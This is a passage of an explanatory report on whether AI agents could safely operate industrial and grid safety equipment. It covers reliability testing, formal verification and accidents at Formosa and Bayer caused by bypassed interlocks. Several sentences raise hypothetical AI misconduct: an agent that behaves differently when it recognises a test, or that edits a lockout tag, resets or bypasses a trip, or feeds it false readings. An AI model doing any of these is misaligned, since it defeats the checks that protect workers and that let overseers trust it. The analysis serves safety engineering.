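The principle is harder to apply to power grids because the person who operates the breaker may be many kilometres from the people at risk. The lockout rule does not cover work on utilities' own lines and substations, which falls under a separate OSHA rule, 29 CFR 1910.269. That rule relies on a "clearance", an assurance that a line is de-energised and will stay that way while a crew works on it.

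The crew leader asks the system operator to de-energise a section of line. Workers or operators open and tag the switches, and make them inoperable where the design permits. If a switch could close automatically or remotely, the utility must also tag its control point and disable that feature if possible. The crew then tests the line for voltage and usually connects it to earth. If somebody closes the breaker by mistake, the earth connection diverts most of the current and trips the protective relays.

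Only the crew leader who requested the clearance may release it, unless the leader has formally handed it over. Before releasing it, the leader must make sure that everyone is clear and that the earth connections are off. As with a padlock, the people on the line decide when the protection ends, but this procedure depends more on communication because the system operator has to understand the message correctly and remove the right tags.

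An AI agent with permission to close breakers would replace the operator who talks with the maintenance crew. A tag that exists only in the control-room software would protect the crew only if the agent could not edit the tag and the software refused every command to close the breaker while the tag was in place. Disabling remote control at the breaker protects the crew better, because the agent's commands to close it then have no effect.

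Automatic reclosers already re-energise overhead power lines without a human decision. Many faults on these lines are brief, such as a lightning strike or a branch that touches a wire and falls away, so the recloser waits, often for a second or less, and closes the breaker again. If the fault is still there, the breaker trips, and after a set number of attempts it stays open. Utilities accept automatic reclosing in ordinary service, when no crew should be touching the line, and disable it when it could endanger workers, including during some work on live lines.

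An agent could reasonably have the same limited permission as a recloser. It might do better by recognising that a wire has fallen and leaving the breaker open. But a recloser follows a fixed sequence that a crew can switch off with one setting. An agent that could also re-energise the line through another breaker would need a block on every route by which power could reach the crew.

### AI in switching and grid control rooms

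Most of the AI tools that grid operators and their suppliers described in 2025 and 2026 prepare information for people. The clearest link to maintenance is a pilot at the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of that state's grid. The operator's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes a large language model that helps verify and coordinate requests to take equipment out of service. Government Technology, a trade publication, reports that the tool can compare a planned outage with earlier ones involving the same equipment and flag a mismatch to operators.

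A developer quoted in Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* gives an example in which there are 200 outages to evaluate and the system picks out the three most important documents and the relevant paragraphs. The system resembles the drawing-checker described above. A wrong answer could still mislead an operator who stopped reading the other documents, but the tool reviews requests and operators still make the decision.

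Other tools also stop short of operating breakers. EPRI (2026), an American research institute for the power industry, offers an assistant that ranks alarms and answers questions about them in plain English. Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026) describes an agent that runs a utility's grid-analysis programs and briefs the operator on the results. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), the Texas grid operator ERCOT likewise treats machine learning as a source of real-time recommendations for its staff. According to Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026), the U.S. Department of Energy is funding further tools for operating the grid and supporting operators in real time.

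*Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) describes a language model that proposes switching during the shutoffs utilities use in dangerous weather to keep power lines from starting wildfires. The researchers trained it to imitate the decisions of a conventional optimisation program that works out which additional lines to open during a shutoff. The model may propose opening a limited number of lines, but never closing any. It writes its plan in a fixed format so that ordinary grid-analysis software can check the plan before anyone acts.

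This open-only design resembles letting AI stop equipment but not restart it, and it cannot energise a line that a crew is working on. It is riskier than it sounds, though, because opening a line removes a path for power and can overload other lines, in the worst case starting a cascade of disconnections. That is a good reason to check each plan against a model of the grid, a step that padlocking the mixer would not require.

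Grid regulators have given little specific guidance on this. The mandatory cybersecurity standards for the North American bulk power system mostly predate generative AI and contain nothing for or against it, according to a commentary on the industry site Energy Central. People who work on grid security are already discussing how to extend those standards to allow AI in systems that monitor or control the grid. A New York audit of utilities' use of AI warned of risk in their "growing dependency" on it, according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

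Record-keeping may be the more immediate obstacle. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. Without that record, errors in a tool that ranks alarms are harder to correct, and if an agent closed a breaker during a clearance, investigators could not tell whether it had missed the tag, misread the crew leader's message or treated the clearance as already released.

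## Whether an AI's reliability can be demonstrated

The first disagreement about AI and safety equipment is over evidence. Supporters of certification believe an assessor can show that an AI fails rarely enough, while those who would keep AI out doubt that anyone can. A one-way permission partly avoids the question, because a plant that claims no risk reduction for its AI has no failure rate to prove. But a plant that wants to rely on the mixer's camera has to know how many people the camera must detect without a miss to show that it is reliable enough.

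### The 3/n rule

Suppose the camera misses a fraction p of the people who come too close to the shaft, and each approach is an independent trial. The chance that it detects n people in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees n detections and no misses can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would make this result less than 5% likely. The largest remaining p satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so this largest p is about 3/n.

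A camera that passes 300 trials without a miss therefore supports a claim of at most 1 miss in 100, which is the weakest claim in the SIL 2 band. For equipment that must work continuously, the same reasoning applies to hours of operation instead of trials. At a failure rate of λ per hour, the chance of running for t hours without failure is e^(−λt), which falls to 5% when λt is about 3.

| Weakest claim in the band | Demands without a failure | Hours without a failure | Years on one machine |
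|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 30 | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 300 | 3 million | 340 |
| SIL 3 | 3,000 | 30 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 30,000 | 300 million | 34,000 |

A good camera can easily fail this test. One that misses 1 person in 200, half the rate the claim allows, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 trials without a miss. After a single miss in 300 trials, the upper bound on its miss rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore limits the chance of both mistakes, accepting a bad system and rejecting a good one. To give this camera an 80% chance of passing, and a camera that misses 1 in 100 no more than a 5% chance, the test needs about 1,950 trials and can allow up to 12 misses.

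The tester also has to decide beforehand when to stop. Someone who keeps adding trials until the figure looks acceptable no longer has 95% confidence in it, though *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) presents a method for programs that keeps its stated confidence whenever testing stops. The confidence level is also a choice. At 99% the rule becomes 4.6/n, so reaching the same bound takes about 50% more trials. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, does not set a required confidence level, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025).

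*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the classic argument about the limits of such testing. It reasons from prior beliefs instead of a confidence level but reaches results of similar size. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it survives another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t), so it has even odds of running for another t₀ hours. To expect a median of a billion hours before the first failure, roughly the standard for critical aircraft systems, the observer would have to watch the program run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

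Finding and fixing faults does not solve this problem. Littlewood and Strigini give data from testing a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the average time between failures, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Testing exposed the common faults early, leaving the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that another part of the standard calls ultra-high reliability very difficult to demonstrate this way.

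Engineers can rate a conventional pressure trip without observing 3,000 real demands, which few trips have had. They combine the known failure rates of its sensor, relays and valve, and inspect logic that is short enough to check. Littlewood and Strigini explain that combining failure rates works for parts that break at random but not for mistakes in the design. When a frozen model fails to detect a crouching worker, the cause is an error that was there from the start, and nobody could have found it by inspecting the model.

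### What breaks the inference for learned systems

The rule assumes that trials are independent and that the failure probability stays constant. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) makes the same assumptions when it models failures on demand. The first assumption is easy to violate with video. Three hundred frames of one worker walking past the mixer are closer to one trial than to 300, because whatever hides the worker in one frame probably hides them in the next.

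Trial conditions must also resemble those in the plant. Suppose testers run 290 trials in clear air and 10 in steam, and the camera's only miss is in steam. The raw miss rate is 1 in 300, or 0.33%. If steam surrounds the mixer for 30% of its working life, the better estimate is 0.3 × 1/10, or 3%, which is nine times as high. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* recommends this kind of re-weighting. It corrects the proportions, but ten trials in steam are still very weak evidence, and it cannot account for a condition that nobody thought to include.

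Updates cause a different problem. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only way to be confident that a repair introduced no new fault seems to be to run the software for a long time again. Retraining can change every parameter of a model at once, so the old version's successes are weak evidence that the new one is reliable. If one person a day comes near the shaft, 300 trials take about ten months, so a vendor that retrains the model every quarter would restart the count before reaching 300.

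This problem is less serious for a camera, because the plant can save video of every past approach and run a new version through all of it in an afternoon. However, a developer who tunes the model until it passes has turned the test into training data. Drift is harder to deal with because the model stays the same while the plant changes. New overalls, different lamps or a relocated drum rack can mean that last year's 300 successes happened under conditions that no longer apply.

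Random testing can't show that a system is reliable against an attacker, because it estimates how often failures occur when nobody is trying to cause them. If a camera fails on one pattern in a billion, random trials will almost certainly miss that pattern, but an attacker who finds it and prints it on a jacket can make the camera fail every time.

### Why an agent is harder to test than a detector

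Engineers can at least define reliability for a detector. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) derives a target for a model that looks for one kind of sign while an aircraft taxis. The model must miss the sign in fewer than 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. A trial is one operation, and a failure is a sign that the system did not confirm. By the 3/n rule, testers could support the claim with 15,000 operations and no misses, which is a large test but one with a defined end.

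For an agent that runs the mixer, it isn't clear what to count. If the agent chooses among ten actions at each of six steps, it can follow a million paths, and an action that is safe on one path may be dangerous on another. For example, shutting the cooling valve is reasonable once the feed has stopped but hazardous before then. The agent may also make several decisions that each look acceptable but together cause harm.

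Replaying recorded data no longer works either, because a recording shows only how the mixer responded to the actions taken at the time. If a new version of the agent would have cut the feed two minutes earlier, the rest of the recording can't be used to test it, because the pressure would have followed a different course. Testers need a plant, or a simulation of one, that reacts to the agent. They also need the agent to behave in the test as it would in service, which is doubtful if it can recognise a test.

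How much testing an agent needs depends on which operation the plant permits. If its only safety action is to request a stop, testers can treat it as a detector and count the hazards it misses, without examining the reasoning behind its requests. Allowing it to reset the pressure trip requires far more evidence. Testers can observe a dangerous reset only when the cause of the trip persists. If it persists in 1 trip in 20, 300 relevant trials require about 6,000 trips. The mixer trips about once every two years, so testers would have to stage nearly all of the trials and show that the staged trips represent real ones.

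### More trials from simulators and fleets

Simulation removes the limit on the number of tests, because a computer can run 3,000 emergencies overnight, including ones that no plant would stage with people present. But the results are only as good as the simulator. In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a simulated plant for testing controller programs and checked it in several ways, including a review by four practitioners, but they have not compared its responses with measurements from physical equipment. For the mixer, a simulator that reproduced the motor and the feed accurately but not the steam would give thousands of successes in the wrong conditions.

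A fleet provides evidence from real conditions. If 1,000 mixers run the same camera, they accumulate 3 million hours in about four months, whereas a single mixer would take 340 years. Littlewood and Strigini accept that large fleets can establish very high reliability, and give American telephone switches as an example, but the evidence arrives only after many copies are in use. They also warn that one program can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Fleet records capture some errors better than others, because operators notice a false stop at once, but nobody may ever learn that the camera overlooked a worker who walked away unhurt.

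Developers can also test two detectors separately and combine the results. If two cameras each pass 100 trials, the upper bound on each one's miss rate is about 3%. Multiplying the bounds gives an upper bound of about 0.09% on how often both miss. Supporting that figure directly would take more than 3,000 joint trials. The shortcut fails if the same scenes are difficult for both cameras. In experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, programs written by separate teams failed together more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are harder than others. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* adds that a fully independent channel for something as complex as automatic emergency braking is usually neither affordable nor desirable.

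### Proving what a small network will do

Formal verification can prove that no input in a given range makes a network produce a forbidden output, which no number of random trials can establish. A verifier searches the range for an input that produces that output. If it can show that none exists, the network is safe on every input in the range, including those an attacker might choose.

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the July 2026 evaluation of entries from eleven teams on 30 sets of problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) records eight teams and 25 sets a year earlier. AI is speeding up this work. Two researchers at Stony Brook University took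 two months to build the tool that came second in 2026, using an AI coding assistant.

The best-known problem set involves 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs, five outputs and about 13,000 parameters. When researchers first checked these networks, some proofs took days and some never finished. The 2026 rules allowed 116 seconds for each proof. In another set, the task is to determine whether a network's proposed generator settings for a power grid could break the limits on voltage or line loading by more than a tolerance. These networks have up to about 680,000 parameters.

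Network size is one obstacle to extending verification further. The largest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million parameters, but it appeared in only 18 of the 3,618 problems, and some of those involved changing only one pixel. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) finds that all existing verifiers are practical only for networks far smaller than any modern foundation model, a class that includes the language models behind most agents. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

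For the mixer's camera, specifying what to prove is harder than dealing with the network's size. The competition includes a cut-down object detector that works on images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property to prove is that if the detector finds an object in an image, it will still find that object after any small change to the pixels. Such a proof is useful against noise and some attacks, but it doesn't cover a worker who crouches behind a drum, because that produces a completely different image. Nobody can write a formula that covers every image containing a person. For the collision networks, however, engineers can state the dangerous region exactly because the inputs are five measured quantities.

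Verifiers can also be wrong. Rounding errors can change the verdict on inputs close to the limit. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect answer and awards 10 for a correct one.

### Letting a conventional trip carry the claim

The most practical reply to the problem of evidence is to let the agent run the mixer but base the safety claim on the ordinary pressure trip, so that less has to be proved about the agent. The SIL 2 trip has a failure probability of 0.005 per demand, so on a mixer that reaches the trip point once in two years, it leaves one unprotected pressure rise in 400 years. An agent with no trip behind it would have to match that rate by itself. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take 1,200 mixer-years without a loss of control. With the trip in place, the agent needs only to keep losses of control to one in two years, which six mixers could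 demonstrate by running for a year without any.

Some evidence of the agent's reliability is still necessary, because if the agent drove the pressure to the limit ten times a year, the same trip would fail to stop the rise about once in 20 years. The calculation also assumes that the agent cannot reset the trip, bypass it or feed it false readings.

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* notes that a "shield", a monitor of this kind that intercepts a robot's unsafe actions as they occur, disrupts the robot's behaviour and takes computing time at every step. One remedy is to prove in advance that the network is safe over most of its range and switch the shield on only in the remainder. A monitor also has to be able to recognise the danger. No simple device can detect a crouching worker the way the trip detects excess pressure, so the camera has the least backup of any component, although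 its reliability is the hardest to demonstrate.

### Using AI to write and prove the interlock

AI could also improve safety equipment without operating it. It could write conventional interlock code and prove that the code meets its specification. The plant would then run that code on an ordinary controller, and the AI would need no permission to trip, reset or bypass anything.

Interlock logic suits this approach because it is short. An industrial controller repeats a scan cycle in which it reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs. The mixer's pressure trip needs only three rules: set a latch if the pressure reading reaches the limit, clear the latch only if someone turns the reset key while the reading is below the limit, and hold the feed valve shut while the latch is set. Engineers would want to prove that the program never commands the valve open while the reading is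 at or above the limit. A tool can show that this holds in the first cycle and that, if it holds in one cycle, it also holds in the next, so it holds in every cycle.

Tools for such proofs predate the current AI models. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has used a verifier for controller programs in production since 2019, according to *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026). The verifier's main engine examines only a limited number of cycles, so it cannot prove a program safe for all of them. *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) describes an open-source successor that can, using a more general form of the two-step argument above.

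AI reduces the expert work needed to prove that software has particular properties. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports on a project in which the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such proofs used to take experts years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs show 239 test programs will finish without a crash or a memory error for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a modelled processor and operating system. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

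Nobody has to read the 180 million lines. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that it doesn't matter if a model hallucinates while writing a proof, because a proof checker, a small program that is itself verified, will reject any invalid step. The plant then has to trust the checker rather than the model. This is much better than testing a camera 300 times. An update is also less of a setback, because the AI can write a new proof for the revised program instead of waiting for another long run of successes.

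However, Anthropic's result is only indirect evidence about interlocks, because a program that never crashes can still open the feed valve at the wrong moment. OpenNET also mentions a proof that a compression routine in the Linux kernel follows its published specification, which is closer to what an interlock needs.

Without a proof, AI-written control code is not yet dependable. Kim and colleagues asked six models to write controller programs for 100 simulated tasks, such as moving a workpiece between machines, and ran the programs under 473 sets of conditions. Each model wrote three separate programs per task, without tools or a chance to revise. Programs by GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from the spring of 2026, completed 84% of the easy cases but only 25% of the hard ones, in which separate jobs shared equipment. In the hard motion-control cases that ran, its programs broke a safety constraint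 65% of the time. Four workflows that generated programs and then checked them brought no consistent improvement.

In one of those experiments, a workflow wrote a program for handing a workpiece to a receiver, along with the properties the program should satisfy. The program passed its checks but never released the workpiece in the simulated plant. It was waiting for confirmation that the receiver had the workpiece, which the receiver could not give until the program released it. The checks did not reveal the error because the properties contained the same misreading as the code.

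Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that, as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes specifying and modelling the system correctly. Their employer sells verification, but the failed handover supports their argument. For the mixer, an AI could prove that the valve shuts at 8 bar even though the vessel is safe only up to 6 bar. If the same AI translates the engineers' specification into formal properties and then writes the code, someone who understands the mixer has to check the translation.

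A proof of the program also can't detect a failed part. Suppose the pressure sensor sticks at a normal reading in 4 of every 1,000 demands, and the valve jams in 5. Even a perfect program can shut the feed only when both work, so the trip still fails about 9 times in 1,000, barely within SIL 2. Technicians have to keep testing the trip however good the proof is. The program may also behave differently in use than in the AI's proof, because a compiler translated it or because the controller's hardware doesn't match the model. *ESBMC-Arduino* calls this the "deployment gap" and tries to close it for one family of open-hardware controllers.

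Littlewood and Strigini expected in 1993 that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but wrote that no problem yet qualified. A pressure trip with three rules is a good candidate. However, assessors have not settled how to treat a language model that writes the trip's program. TR 5469 identifies no adequate methods for using class III technology, which probably includes language models, even as a development tool. An assessor could reasonably reply that the finished program is conventional software, which anyone can read, test and prove again with a different tool.

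## How well people use and respect safety controls

Reserving safety controls for people protects workers only if people use them well, and much of the evidence is discouraging. Seven workers died at two American chemical plants after staff bypassed interlocks designed to prevent the conditions that killed them. Surveys suggest that defeated safeguards are common in ordinary factories too.

### Formosa: an interlock that an air hose could defeat

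The Formosa plant in Illiopolis, Illinois, made PVC plastic by reacting vinyl chloride, a highly flammable chemical, under heat and pressure. After each batch, an operator washed out the empty reactor and drained the water to the floor through a valve at the bottom. Opening that valve on a running reactor could release its contents into the building, so an interlock held the valve shut whenever the reactor pressure was above 10 psi (about 0.7 bar).

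On 23 April 2004, an operator was cleaning a reactor called D306. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007), the operator probably went by mistake to D310, which stood in the same position in another group of four reactors. D310 was running at about 70 psi, so its bottom valve would not open. The operator probably thought the valve was faulty, disconnected its air lines and attached an emergency air hose that forced it open. The escaping vapour exploded within about five minutes, killing five workers and severely injuring three. The operator was among the dead, so investigators inferred the mistake from the positions of the valves and hoses.

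The plant's previous owner, Borden Chemical, had added the air hose so that operators could bypass the interlock in an emergency. If a reactor overheated, they were supposed to connect it to an empty one, which meant opening the bottom valve at a pressure the interlock did not allow. A supervisor had to authorise the hose's use but did not have to be present. Anyone could reach the hose, and nothing alerted other staff when someone used it. Operators on the lower floor couldn't see whether a reactor was running and did not normally carry radios, so they had to climb the stairs to check.

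In 1992 a team reviewing the plant's hazards recommended that a supervisor witness every bypass and that the hose system require a supervisor's key, but Borden adopted neither recommendation. About two months before the explosion, another operator used the hose without permission and emptied a running reactor into the wrong tank. Formosa retrained its operators and set a 1 April deadline for redesigning the bypass. Staff met several times but could not agree on a design, and the deadline passed three weeks before the explosion.

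The Board recommended that Formosa adopt site-wide rules on who may approve a bypass and what steps they must take. It also recommended that the company design its processes so that human error is less likely to cause a catastrophe, and analyse its most dangerous hazards more rigorously. After the explosion, Formosa's other American PVC plants began requiring a manager's signature for each bypass, alternative safeguards during it, and a new review every 24 hours. The Board concluded that such a policy, together with physical control of the air hoses, would probably have prevented the deaths.

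Locks that need two people's keys can also fail. At its Delaware City plant, Formosa put two locks on each reactor's bottom valve and gave one key to the cleaning operator and the other to the control-room operator, so that a second person would judge whether the valve should be opened. In May 2005 the control-room operator handed over the second key without checking which reactor it would be used on. The cleaning operator went to the wrong reactor, opened both locks and released about 2,500 pounds of vinyl chloride.

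An interlock on a different valve might have worked better at Illiopolis. The emergency procedure needed the bottom valve and a transfer valve, but the fatal release went through the bottom valve and a drain valve. If high pressure had also locked the drain valve, operators could still have moved the contents to another reactor but could not easily have emptied them onto the floor. This would not have prevented the earlier mistake, in which the contents went through the transfer valve to the wrong tank.

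### Bayer: a bypass that had become routine

At the Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, West Virginia, a vessel called a residue treater destroyed leftover methomyl, an insecticide that gives off heat as it decomposes. Operators were supposed to partly fill the vessel with solvent and heat it to about 135 °C before adding any methomyl. The hot solvent would dilute the methomyl, break it down as it arrived and absorb the heat. If methomyl collected in a cold vessel, it could later decompose all at once.

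The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) found that some operators routinely bypassed a temperature interlock. It was one of the interlocks meant to keep the feed valve shut until the vessel was hot enough and liquid was circulating. The operators told investigators that the heater could reach only about 130 °C, so they opened the valve a few degrees early and let the reaction supply the remaining heat. This had worked before because the vessel was nearly hot enough and already contained solvent.

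On 28 August 2008, the plant was restarting after a long shutdown with a new vessel and a new control system, and the crew had skipped the solvent fill. An operator bypassed the temperature interlock as usual, and programmers had left the circulation interlock bypassed. That evening the liquid was at only 60 to 65 °C, and investigators later estimated that it was at least 40% methomyl. The heater was not working because a steam valve was closed. When the temperature rose anyway, the operator thought the heater was responsible, but the methomyl was already decomposing.

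The control-room operator saw the pressure in the vessel rise, suspected a blocked vent, and sent two employees to check it. The vessel exploded at about 10:33 p.m., while they were near it. Both employees died, one of them 41 days later, and eight other people received treatment for possible chemical exposure.

Bayer's control system protected safety interlocks with passwords, but supervisors commonly stayed logged in during start-ups so that operators could bypass interlocks they found troublesome. The company's hazard review had assumed that the interlocks would always be active. The Board recommended that Bayer check such assumptions and examine the risk of people deliberately bypassing safeguards. It also asked for an independent study of the site's control rooms, covering fatigue, training and how well the displays suited the operators.

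After a fatal explosion in the same production unit in 1993, under an earlier owner, investigators had already recommended better procedures for temporary bypasses during start-up. The problem persists elsewhere in the industry. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2022) again listed the disabling of safety interlocks among the issues in its report on the chemical company Kuraray America.

The two accidents need different remedies. At Illiopolis, a second person checking the reactor number could have caught the mistake. At Institute, several people knew about the bypass and thought it was normal, so a second signature might have changed little. A heater that reached the required temperature would have removed the usual reason for the bypass.

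### How often workers defeat safeguards

*Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), a study by German accident insurers, collected estimates from about 1,000 people, mostly safety specialists, and examined about 200 machines with defeated safeguards. In the full report, available from DGUV, the insurers' umbrella body, 940 respondents estimated that just under 37% of protective devices on metalworking machines were defeated permanently or part of the time. DGUV's English press release applied the 37% to machines instead of devices, and said "at least". The figure is an average of opinions, since nobody inspected a representative sample.

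DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published in 2024, reports a newer survey of 839 people, most of them safety professionals, across many industries. They estimated that safeguards were defeated on 27.2% of machines, temporarily on 17.2% and permanently on 10%. This doesn't show that the problem has shrunk since 2006, because the earlier survey covered different industries and counted devices rather than machines. However, 57% of respondents to the newer survey thought that workers defeated safeguards on fewer machines than ten years earlier, while 19% thought the number had grown.

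The survey recruited people through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media, so those with a particular interest in the subject may have been more likely to answer. British evidence is similar but more limited. HSE's *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks* reports that managers, supervisors and operators of computer-controlled machine tools saw defeating interlocks as "the norm". HSE warns that the study was small and may not represent the whole industry.

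Workers usually defeat safeguards to get a job done. In the newer German survey, 63% of respondents named fault-finding among the tasks where this happened most, and about half named setting up or repairing a machine. These tasks often require someone to watch the machine move at close range, which a closed guard prevents. In the 2006 case studies, about a quarter of operators said the benefit was faster work, and about 9% said the process could not run otherwise. *Playing Dangerously with Fire* (Hofmann, 2022) likewise attributes most cases to safeguards that don't suit how people have to use the machine.

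Defeating a safeguard for one task also creates a hazard during others. In more than two thirds of the 2006 cases where workers defeated a safeguard for a particular task, they left it defeated when the machine returned to automatic running. On a six-point scale, operators rated the danger at 2.5 on average, while inspectors rated it at 4.2. DGUV's report suggests that operators come to see a defeated safeguard as harmless because most shifts pass without an injury. Bayer's operators had had a similar experience with their interlock.

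Managers and manufacturers contribute to the problem. Half of the newer survey's respondents knew of a superior who was aware that someone had defeated a safeguard. At companies that tolerated the practice, 37% of respondents reported an accident caused by it, compared with 18% at companies that did not. More than a fifth had seen a manufacturer's staff defeat a safeguard during installation or servicing.

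Estimates of the total harm are rough. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022), citing the newer survey, attributes about 10,000 work injuries a year in Germany to defeated safeguards, but surveying safety specialists does not give a direct count of injuries.

American lockout figures are hard to interpret for a similar reason. OSHA's inspectors recorded about 2,200 violations of the lockout rule in fiscal year 2025, but they do not visit a random sample of workplaces, so the count does not show how common non-compliance is. OSHA has long estimated that compliance with the rule prevents about 120 deaths and 50,000 injuries a year. That estimate supports keeping the personal padlock, but it does not measure how many people are hurt when someone fails to use it.

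### What bypassing does to a safety calculation

A safety integrity level does not normally account for someone switching the trip off. The mixer's pressure trip, for example, fails in 5 of every 1,000 demands when active, but in all of them when bypassed. If the pressure reaches the trip point once every two years and is equally likely to do so during a bypass, even short bypasses add substantially to the risk.

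| Share of time the trip is bypassed | Failures per 1,000 demands | Average time between unprotected pressure rises |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 5 | 400 years |
| 1% | about 15 | about 134 years |
| 10% | about 105 | about 19 years |
| Always | 1,000 | 2 years |

A SIL 2 trip that is bypassed a tenth of the time therefore performs slightly worse than the weakest SIL 1 function. A better trip would hardly help, because even one that never failed while active would leave an unprotected pressure rise every 20 years. The real figures could be worse, because people often bypass safeguards during start-ups and repairs, when the process is least stable.

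Engineers usually assume that an operator will fail to respond correctly to an alarm about 1 time in 10, provided that the alarm is clear and the operator knows what to do and has enough time to do it. This is a planning convention, and a particular crew may do better or worse. If the mixer had only an alarm and an operator, engineers should expect an unanswered pressure rise about once in 20 years. That is about the same rate as with a trip that is bypassed a tenth of the time.

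The Formosa report discusses layer of protection analysis, in which engineers count only safeguards that work independently of one another and whose effectiveness they can check. They do not count written procedures as independent protection, because procedures depend on the same human performance they are meant to improve. The Board thought Formosa's interlock would probably not have counted either, because its bypass was easy to use, poorly controlled and impossible to trace.

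Many nuclear reactors are designed to need no operator action in the first 30 minutes after an accident begins, so automatic systems have to keep the plant safe while the crew works out what has happened. Bayer's operator had far less time. The high-pressure alarm came about 8 minutes before the explosion according to the main account in the Board's report, or 14 minutes according to a chart in its appendix. The operator quickly switched the vessel to full cooling and sent people to look at the vent, but by then the cooling system could not have stopped the reaction.

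### When people approve a machine's advice

Some companies propose that an AI agent recommend an action and a person approve it. This can lead to automation bias, where the person relies on the agent's advice instead of checking the other evidence.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested how a computer aid affects people's decisions in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Student volunteers monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some with an aid that was usually right and some without. People with the aid missed about 40% of the events it failed to report, while people without one missed about 3% of those events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, people followed it about two thirds of the time, even though it contradicted the gauges, which they knew were always correct.

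Students in a simulator may be easier to mislead than trained operators, but experts can be misled too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, all groups classified about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

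Suppose an agent that proposes resets of the mixer's pressure trip is wrong 1 time in 100. If the person approving the resets catches 90% of the errors, 1 in 1,000 proposals leads to a wrong reset. If the person catches only 45%, as the most experienced radiologists did, the rate is 5.5 in 1,000. The 45% is only an illustration, because reading scans differs from running a mixer. An operator might do better with an independent pressure gauge and time to read it, or worse after approving hundreds of correct proposals in a row.

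Approval still stops nearly half of the errors in this example, but managers who expect it to catch nine in ten would underestimate their plant's risk by a factor of more than five. The Delaware City accident also suggests that approval can become a formality even when no AI is involved.

### A system that acts when the pilot cannot

Fighter pilots cannot always respond to an alarm. A hard turn can drain blood from the brain and make them lose consciousness, and they can also become disoriented or concentrate too long on a target. In 2014, the U.S. Air Force began fitting its F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system. The system continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up, then returns control to the pilot.

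In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn in an F-16 over Arizona. The aircraft dived at more than 600 knots while an instructor in another aircraft radioed the student to recover. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it out of the dive, and the student regained consciousness and landed safely. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots since 2014.

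The system's designers also had to avoid false activations, since an unexpected pull-up could endanger a pilot who was flying low on purpose. They made it wait until almost the last moment, by which time a conscious pilot would normally have acted. The pilot can also override it with a switch on the control stick. Because the system stays out of the way during ordinary flying, pilots have little reason to turn it off, whereas many machine guards obstruct people throughout routine work.

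An override makes sense in a cockpit partly because the pilot can often see the ground and will suffer the consequences of a mistake. It also takes a deliberate act, so a pilot who has passed out cannot use it by accident. The Formosa operator faced the consequences too, but could not see the reactor's pressure from the lower floor. Someone who faces the danger therefore also needs the right information to judge reliably when to override a safeguard.

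### What this supports, and why it is not yet a case for AI agents

The F-16 system is evidence for automatic stopping where a person may have too little time or may be unable to act. The two chemical accidents are reasons to make bypasses harder to start and easier to notice. A plant could require a key that releases only the valve on the correct reactor, sound an alarm for as long as a bypass lasts, and end each bypass automatically after a set time. Managers should also find out why people want the bypass. If Bayer had tightened its passwords but kept the weak heater, operators would still have had a reason to look for a way around the interlock.

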